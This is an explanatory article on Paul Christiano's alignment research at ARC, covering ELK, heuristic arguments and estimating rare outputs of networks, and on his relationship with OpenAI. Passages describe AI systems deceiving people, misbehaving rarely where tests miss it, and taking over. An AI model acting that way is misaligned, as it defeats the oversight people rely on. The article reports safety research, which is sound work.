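Christiano said his optimism came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and that it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. He also gave some reasons for optimism. The problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and he felt he had made a lot of progress since. Many modern AI methods are simple algorithms that look good on paper and work well at a large scale, so perhaps an alignment method could do the same. He had also noticed that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find a clear reason why they can't.

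The last of these is probably his best argument, but it has a weakness. Mathematicians usually know exactly what they are trying to prove, whereas nobody has a precise definition of a "plausible story". Christiano considered this one big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. He replied that early cryptographers had started with equally informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and gradually turned them into exact definitions. He hoped there was a similarly precise problem behind his own stories. He also noted that academics tend to choose problems they have a good chance of solving, which may make theory look more tractable than it is.

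Most of Christiano's hope for humanity didn't depend on this research. In the comments on the post, he estimated that his extra optimism about new alignment methods removed perhaps 25–50% of the total risk from misalignment. A bigger reason he disagreed with pessimists was that he thought "winging it" was much more likely to work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

Christiano told Filan that if the theory wasn't making progress, he would pretty much know by the end of 2022 and could wind it down. He and his colleagues set themselves the same date for significant progress on ELK, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

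## What research on this premise produced, 2022 to 2026

### The ELK contest

ARC had given itself until the end of 2022 to make significant progress on ELK, and it began the year by asking the public for help. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for ways to train a reporter that answers honestly. An entry could win $5,000 without solving the whole problem, as long as none of the counterexamples ARC had already published broke it. To win $50,000, an idea had to be new to ARC and either very promising or so robust that breaking it required a new idea.

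ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. Some entries contained ideas or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC had underestimated how similar the entries would be.

One of the winners, Sam Marks, proposed a method based on continuity. Suppose a thief steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in place. The screen goes up faster on each attempt, and on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames, so the camera doesn't record it rising. An honest reporter gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened, but a human simulator switches from "gone" to "still there". Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers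 jump when the world has barely changed.

ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor but may greatly change its description of the world, so an honest reporter's answers would change greatly too.

Other entrants wanted to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. ARC noted that this resembles a common hope among AI researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because each update is small. But a predictor might learn a second, completely different way of predicting. An honest reporter would then need a whole new translation, and adding a human simulator during training might be easier.

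ARC acknowledged in the contest rules that such failures "may or may not come up in practice", so some of the proposals might still work on real networks. I think the contest was weak evidence against the premise. If a method that works in every case were easy to find, nearly 200 attempts would have had a decent chance of finding it, although most entrants had only a few weeks.

The contest did better at finding researchers, which was its main purpose according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, later joined ARC.

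### Estimates that further argument can revise

In the contest rules, ARC wrote that better data alone probably wouldn't solve ELK. It suspected that training would have to take account of a network's internal structure as well as its answers. That requires a way to express why a network behaves as it does. A mathematical proof would be ideal, but researchers currently have no hope of proving much about a network with billions of parameters. ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate based on the reasoning so far. That estimate can change when someone adds another argument.

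Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The presumption is that two things are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center described the paper's open problem as central to its approach to ELK.

Suppose a network raises an alarm when conditions A and B both hold, and each holds for half of all inputs. With no other information, the estimate is

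P(A and B) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Someone then shows that A and B depend on the same part of the input, and that B holds in 80% of the cases where A does. The new estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The increase of 0.15 over the original 0.25 is the covariance of A and B, which measures how much they tend to occur together. Another argument could change the estimate again. The original estimate was still reasonable given what anyone knew at the time.

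People often reason like this informally. The paper asked whether a general procedure could do it, and left the question open.

In the diamond example, ARC hoped to use such arguments roughly as follows:

1. Find an explanation for why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond in the training clips. The camera frames agree with each other far more than chance would suggest, because there is a diamond in front of the camera.
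2. When the predictor expects a diamond in a new clip, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
3. If it doesn't, treat the clip as suspicious. If someone has hacked the camera, the frames still agree, but for a different reason.

The Alignment Research Center describes the aim as identifying when a new input may lead to anomalous behaviour. The big advantage over the earlier approaches is that nobody has to translate the AI's concepts into human ones or know what hacking looks like. But a network can also do something harmless for an unusual reason, so the method could raise many false alarms. It also requires an explanation of the normal behaviour, and ARC has spent most of its time since then on how to find one.

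The new approach kept part of the 2021 premise, since it still depends on there being an explanation to find. ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would read them instead, so the approach doesn't depend on networks having parts that people can follow.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano divided ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep ending up on one side of the table, somebody can eventually work out why. He thought this was very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain such patterns.

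The second bet is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern. Christiano gave this less than even odds. Mathematicians have found and explained patterns by hand, but training finds far more complex ones. He hopes that an automatic search similar to training can find their explanations too.

### Estimating rare outputs

By autumn 2024 ARC was also working on a more testable problem, estimating how often a model does something very rare. If a model misbehaves once in a billion uses, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, but the misbehavior may still occur when millions of customers use the model.

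Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried several ways of estimating the probability of a rare output. One, activation extrapolation, models the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare output. It beat plain random sampling, but importance sampling did better. Importance sampling samples more heavily from inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for that bias.

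This was a disappointing result for ARC's approach, because activation extrapolation was closer to the kind of reasoning it wanted to develop, and it performed worse than a cleverer form of sampling. According to a summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. This made the problem more tractable but took ARC further from anything a lab could use.

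### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a single target, matching the accuracy of random sampling. Neyman acknowledged in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that ARC had previously had no particular benchmark for whether its estimates were good enough. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the claim that, given a suitable explanation of a network, an algorithm can reason about the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same amount of time.

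Neyman gave an example of how much structure can help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent things go wrong, each with probability one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10<sup>18</sup>, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs. Someone who knows about the three parts can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

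ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from reasoning about the network's structure. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs but keep an estimate of 0 for the average of the rest until it had an explanation for the 1s. Neyman defended this counterintuitive behavior by arguing that sampling shows there is a reason for the pattern without showing what it is. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

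The first version of the principle also allowed the explanation to simply state the answer. Neyman closed this loophole by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a version in which finding the explanation takes about as long as training the network. This would roughly double the cost of training, which Neyman called "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". This standard is looser than Christiano's in 2021, when he would accept only a small extra cost.

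### Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

ARC's main result so far came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network, with random weights like those networks have before training. Christiano and Hilton were the senior authors.

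The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run many inputs through the network and average the outputs. The new algorithm instead describes the inputs with numbers called cumulants and calculates how each layer changes them, through to the output, without running the network.

First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, like the 0.15 in the alarm example, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them takes longer but usually gives a better estimate in a wide network. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n<sup>K</sup>. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error to about an eighth.

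Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm beats sampling when the network is wide enough. For a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a fairly demanding accuracy target, and polynomial activation functions (the simple functions a network applies between layers). Real networks mostly use other functions, so the researchers tested one of the most common, ReLU, on networks up to 256 units wide:

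| Test at width 256 | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 hidden layers | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 hidden layers | Worse than sampling once the algorithm tracked fourth-order cumulants |
| Rare outputs, 4 hidden layers | Error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could handle |

The comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the algorithms often lose to sampling, because ARC hasn't seriously tried to optimise the code.

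The result on rare outputs probably matters most for safety. With 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any output rarer than about one in 5,700. For a similar amount of computation, the new algorithm gave usable estimates for outputs as rare as about one in 570,000. Ordinary training may never include a dangerous event this rare, so the model may not learn to avoid it. Training on a good estimate of the event's probability could fix this.

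The researchers tried this kind of training on a toy problem, in which a network of width 8 learned to imitate one of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The basic method dates from the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that its new target had led it to the details that made the method accurate. When the researchers removed two of these details, the error no longer shrank as networks got wider. The earlier theory was therefore useful, but ARC needed a concrete benchmark to get a strong result from it.

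The algorithm has no comparable guarantee for trained networks. It relies on the assumption that the activity in each layer is close to a bell curve and that only the simplest deviations matter. Training can make particular complicated deviations important, and the algorithm has no way to identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice", which it would update after each step of training. It compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only one layer is trained.

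The 2026 paper is good evidence that reasoning from a network's weights can beat running it. It is weak evidence for the 2021 premise that a method could work whatever a network had learned, because the networks in the paper hadn't learned anything.

ARC has since announced a contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs AI competitions, to improve ARC's algorithms for random MLPs. Judges can compare an entry's estimates with the right answers, whereas in the 2022 contest they had to decide whether they could imagine an entry failing.

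### METR and ARC's current leadership

In 2022 Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, started a team inside ARC to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The team, which ARC's founding plan hadn't mentioned, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. In September 2023 ARC announced that the team would become independent, and that December it took the name METR.

Christiano leads ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, which he posted by early August 2026, he announced that he was back as executive director and that Hilton was staying as vice-president of research. Sources that name Hilton as ARC's head probably describe the period when Christiano was away. ARC's staff page still listed Christiano after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September.

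### The 2021 forecast

Christiano forecast a good chance that big improvements would come within a few years and that leading labs would adopt them. More than five years later, ARC doesn't have an alignment method that labs could use on their best models, and it says it is "a long way" from being able to train such models with its estimates. Because the improvements haven't come, nobody has really tested the forecast about adoption. Christiano didn't put a number on "good chance", so it is hard to say how badly he misjudged it.

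In 2021 Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks workable. In the later *Returning to ARC*, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The two estimates aren't quite comparable because only the second has a deadline, which he now thinks could be very close. The lower estimate could therefore reflect greater pessimism about the time available rather than about the theory.

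Christiano now calls ARC's approach the most promising "backup plan" in case existing methods fail. He estimates a 20–30% chance that those methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also thinks most alignment effort should go towards building scientific understanding, and only a little towards fundamentally new methods.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, one reader objected that existing methods don't even align today's models, so it makes little sense to talk about them scaling up. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He thought developers could push existing methods much harder than they do, and called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

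He still thinks the project is worth it, and estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could, for example, cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC's current bet fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ELK was still unsolved when the 2022 deadline passed, and ARC changed its approach instead of giving up.

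## Later evidence on whether he left over a disagreement

The most direct evidence is a forum comment from August 2022, in which Christiano criticised OpenAI for speeding up AI development. He wrote that safety-minded staff had pushed back on several of the company's decisions, and that this was related to many departures, "though not directly my own". He made the comment during a long argument about who had left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and why.

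### The argument about an exodus

The argument began with *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) by Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time. Hilton listed as a misconception the idea that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. He pointed out that of the seven people on Christiano's old team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none were at Anthropic. Sam Altman and Mira Murati had reviewed a draft, though Hilton said the views were his own.

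Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Hilton posted, replied that this was literally true but would give readers the wrong impression. As he understood it, many people had joined OpenAI in various roles, including engineering, because they cared about safety, and they disagreed strongly with the leadership, mostly about safety. When Dario Amodei left, others lost much of their hope of doing safety research at OpenAI. Habryka said some followed Amodei to Anthropic, some went to Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, and others, such as Christiano, "did their own thing".

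Another commenter listed some of the people Hilton's count left out. Dario Amodei wasn't officially on the alignment team but had co-authored its summarisation paper. The others listed were Daniela Amodei, several people from the policy team, and Chris Olah, who had led a separate team on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The commenter added that OpenAI had since hired others who cared about alignment, including Jan Leike, and warned that being on the list didn't imply any ill will.

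Hilton conceded part of this and added a note that his count wasn't a complete picture of the split. He later regretted bringing up Anthropic at all. He had only wanted to show that OpenAI could still do alignment research. He estimated that about 30 researchers there worked on alignment and about 100 on making models more capable. Habryka thought the equivalent of about ten people worked full-time on safety, because he didn't count some projects that Hilton did.

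Hilton and Habryka were probably both right, since Hilton was counting one team and Habryka was describing everyone at OpenAI who cared about safety. Habryka also found it interesting that nobody on the official safety team had gone straight to Anthropic, apart from Amodei. If the team had walked out in protest, some of its members would probably have followed Amodei. But this is only weak evidence about Christiano, who did leave and may have seen things differently from the people he managed.

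Habryka's evidence about Christiano is weak too. He never claimed to know the details, and said he might be "totally wrong". His explanation also fits poorly with Christiano's advice in 2021 to people thinking of applying to OpenAI.

### What Christiano said about OpenAI

In the comments under Hilton's post, one reader asked why OpenAI's leaders would keep building AI if they believed it might kill everyone. Christiano first described a common view at the company that dangerous AI would arrive at about the same time whatever OpenAI did, because progress depended mostly on better hardware and on research elsewhere. People who held this view therefore thought it mattered more who built the AI, and how.

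Christiano disagreed. He thought OpenAI had made AI arrive meaningfully sooner and hadn't adequately considered the downside of doing so. He thought people there cared less than he did about future generations, and that they still held some mistaken views because many of them hadn't thought carefully enough about the future. He wrote that if OpenAI were focused on making the long-term future good, it should not be releasing improved systems and probably shouldn't even be developing them.

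Christiano did take seriously one of OpenAI's arguments for speeding up AI development. If researchers develop AI slowly while computer chips keep getting cheaper, somebody may later be able to scale it up very suddenly, which would be more disruptive. People call this a "hardware overhang". Christiano thought the effect was real, and larger than the benefit of the extra work that safety researchers could have done if AI had advanced more slowly. But he thought the other drawbacks of speeding up, including less time for the safety community to grow, outweighed the benefit of reducing the overhang. He suspected that people at OpenAI had accepted the argument partly because it suited them.

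He also thought that OpenAI's critics on the forum exaggerated. He guessed that making AI arrive a year earlier reduced humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. He suspected that the harm OpenAI had done by speeding up AI didn't outweigh everything else it had done, good or bad.

By August 2022 Christiano disagreed with OpenAI about something very important, but it is less clear how much of this he believed when he left. He had often heard the company's arguments while he worked there, but he didn't say whether he was one of the people who pushed back. His harshest judgement, that OpenAI shouldn't be releasing better systems, was about the company in 2022.

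The word "directly" allows for an indirect cause, and the disputes were probably one. Christiano linked them to his colleagues' departures, and he had already said that those departures affected when he left. Without the disputes, he might have stayed longer before returning to theory.

This is still Christiano's own account of his motives, but the rest of the comment makes it more believable. If he had been hiding a dispute to stay on good terms with OpenAI, he would be unlikely to have publicly listed his objections to the company in the same paragraph.

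### His defence of RLHF

Christiano was much kinder about his old team's work than about the company. In the same thread, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accused OpenAI of paying "lip service" to safety. Wentworth included RLHF in this, saying it obviously wasn't even an attempt to solve the problems that could kill people.

Christiano replied that plenty of machine learning researchers considered their own work real alignment research and Wentworth's useless. He said they could accuse Wentworth of not doing alignment, but it would be more accurate to say that both sides were working on alignment and disagreed about how to do it. He added that plenty of people thought his own work was useless too.

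Wentworth also objected on technical grounds that RLHF makes early, visible failures rarer. Developers who write a reward by hand will usually see the AI do something stupid while it is still weak, which warns them. With RLHF, the first serious failure might come when the AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Another commenter argued that if RLHF gets closer to what people want than a handwritten reward does, developers can train an AI harder before anything goes wrong. Wentworth accepted that this was reasonable, but said that nobody knows how much harder.

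Habryka was more worried that RLHF pushed developers towards AI systems that are harder to align. He thought this was particularly true of WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to search the web. Christiano thought Habryka was comparing RLHF with the wrong alternative. Without RLHF, developers would presumably get the same work out of models that only predict text, and those models would have to be much more intelligent. He thought this was considerably more likely to produce an AI that deceives people.

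Christiano thought almost all of OpenAI's effect on the speed of AI progress came from training larger models, or from products that brought in money and hype. RLHF makes such products better, which weakens this argument as a defence of RLHF. He accepted that if OpenAI's commercial success was itself dangerous, then a project like WebGPT deserved blame roughly in proportion to its share of the company's activities.

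His defence makes it less likely that he left because he felt OpenAI had misused his research. But he evidently objected to how fast the company was moving.

### A trustee at Anthropic

By late 2023 Christiano also had a role in governing Anthropic as a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the company's board. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked him about this role and about when he would be happy for humans to hand over the future to AI.

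Christiano said he would be unhappy if Anthropic decided for itself that an AI was ready, and he didn't want to make that decision himself either. He thought an AI company should build the technology in a way that leaves humanity's options open. If the only way to cope with an AI was to give it control of the world, he thought the company shouldn't have been building it.

Christiano's role as an Anthropic trustee is very weak evidence about why he had left OpenAI, though it is good evidence that he was still on good terms with Anthropic's founders. He may have agreed with them about a lot, but a trustee's job is to hold the company to its mission, so the role doesn't show that he had taken their side against OpenAI. He also spoke as someone who didn't want any AI company, including Anthropic, to have too much say, and he told Patel that tech companies are organised in the wrong way for building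 AI systems that are more than tools.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported something that made former employees' silence harder to interpret. OpenAI had been asking people who left to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Willison (2024) quotes her summary, which adds that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. It worked like this:

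1. New employees signed paperwork about their equity, which for many of them was worth more than their salary. One line said that they had to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or they would lose all of it, including the part they had already earned.
2. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue, so few people gave this line much thought.
3. When they left, OpenAI gave them a much longer document, which also contained the ban on criticism and the ban on mentioning it.
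4. People who signed still depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because they could sell their equity only at events that the company ran.

Altman apologised, said he hadn't known about this, and offered to help any former employee who was worried about an old agreement. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024) includes his apology and expresses doubt that he could have been unaware. Within about two weeks of Piper's report, OpenAI emailed former employees to release them from the ban. It said publicly that it was releasing everyone except those whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan still raised the clauses in a letter to Altman later that year (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

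Christiano doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) estimated that more than 500 people may have done so. It named him among the former employees in important safety and policy jobs who might still be under the ban, and invited them to say so if they weren't. Some of his former colleagues have described their own position:

| Former employee | What is publicly known |
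|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | Signed, and OpenAI released her in 2024 |
| Jacob Hilton | Signed, and OpenAI released him in 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Refused to sign |
| Geoffrey Irving | Didn't sign, and apparently never got the offer |
| Evan Hubinger | Not under the agreement |
| Paul Christiano | No known statement |

Irving led the team before Christiano, and Piper took his case as a sign that OpenAI hadn't always required the agreement. But one former employee said the threat to people's equity applied to those who left after 2019, as Christiano did. One forum commenter put the chance that Christiano had signed at about 50%, which seems reasonable.

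Signing might not have changed much. Barnes had assumed the ban didn't cover reasonable or factual criticism, and said fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She thought researchers held back more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over their careers and their friends' careers, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. She also liked an idea Christiano had published in 2018, in which a company could "underline" particular promises and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions for everyone to see.

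Christiano's 2022 comment is the best evidence that the exit agreement, if he signed it, didn't silence him. In the comment, he criticised OpenAI's strategy nearly two years before the company released anyone from the agreement. He might still have kept quiet about a personal quarrel or something a particular executive had done. Ordinary confidentiality would have covered some of that even if he had never signed.

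His silence about a quarrel is weaker evidence if he was bound by one of these agreements, as a commenter under Hilton's post pointed out in 2022 about lack of criticism in general. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a person who left over a quarrel has a 60% chance of talking about it within a few years if they are free to, and a 20% chance if they have signed. The chance of silence is then 40% for someone free to talk and 80% for someone who signed, compared with 100% if there was no quarrel.

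| Did he sign? | Chance of silence after a quarrel | How strongly silence favours "no quarrel" |
|---|---|---|
| No | 40% | 2.5 to 1 |
| Yes | 80% | 1.25 to 1 |
| Even chance | 60% | About 1.7 to 1 |

On these numbers, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of a quarrel would lower that to about 38%. His silence is some evidence against a quarrel, but not nearly enough to settle the question.

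Christiano has probably been free to speak since mid-2024. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released almost everyone, and guessed that this included all the people in prominent policy jobs, if they had ever signed. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, such as Ilya Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders. Christiano had managed a small team, so he is less likely to be one of them. But by then he was working for the government, and Hilton pointed out that people in such jobs usually avoid criticising AI companies in public so as not to look partisan. His silence since 2024 is therefore little evidence about whether he left over a disagreement.

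Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same month as Piper's report. He publicly complained, among other things, that the company had given his team too few resources, as Zvi Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024). Christiano has never described his own exit from the same job in similar terms.

### Working for the government

By May 2024 Christiano was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the OpenAI Foundation, he worked there on testing the most advanced AI models, including for abilities that matter to national security, and on ways to reduce the risks. He stayed on when the administration changed.

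The exit agreements were awkward for him in this job. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that the public couldn't trust someone to evaluate OpenAI's models if he had promised not to criticise the company. It also argued that another clause, against "interfering" with OpenAI's business relationships, banned almost anything that might make the company less valuable. Hilton thought the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business contacts, and he would have been surprised if anyone had felt constrained in their official work.

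The argument was about a possible conflict of interest. It is weak evidence about Christiano's 2021 departure from OpenAI, because he could have taken the job whether or not he had left happily.

### Back to OpenAI

Hilton, by contrast, had become much more critical of OpenAI, which he once defended. In March 2026 he added a warning to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that many of its claims were no longer true and that readers should be wary because OpenAI and its leadership had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". Christiano presumably knew Hilton's views, since Hilton was one of his closest colleagues at ARC.

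Six months later, on 9 September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs and which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board as well, but the Foundation said he would attend that board as a non-voting observer.

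Christiano is keeping his government post as a senior technical adviser at CAISI and will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. This is a big restriction because he had spent much of his time there on evaluations. But it addresses a more serious conflict than the one people worried about in 2024, because he now has a duty to OpenAI's nonprofit and could otherwise have been testing its competitors.

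In the Foundation's announcement, Christiano said that AI had advanced very rapidly in the past year and that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". He said this made the committee's work "more important and more challenging than ever", and that he was excited to help. The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

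The appointment is easier to explain if he left on decent terms. A company doesn't usually invite back someone who left angrily, and someone who distrusted Altman as deeply as Amodei did would probably have refused. But almost six years had passed, and OpenAI had restructured in October 2025 after a year of reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to whom it promised changes to its governance. Christiano could have had a serious disagreement in 2020 and still thought the new arrangement gave him a real chance to improve things.

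He also could have taken the job while still unhappy with OpenAI. In 2022 he criticized the company for not properly weighing the downsides of moving fast, and a seat on the committee that oversees its safety practices lets him press that point from inside. He would have had less reason to join if he thought OpenAI was already careful enough.

Open Philanthropy had also tried to influence OpenAI several years earlier, hoping to improve its approach to safety and governance. It recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI as part of a deal that gave Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, a seat on OpenAI's board. In the 2022 thread, one commenter worried that OpenAI had influenced Open Philanthropy instead, because OpenAI later made both Karnofsky's fiancée, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario vice-presidents. Another replied that each side had probably been trying to influence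 the other.

If OpenAI ignores Christiano's advice, having him on the board could give it the "social cover" he worried about in 2021.
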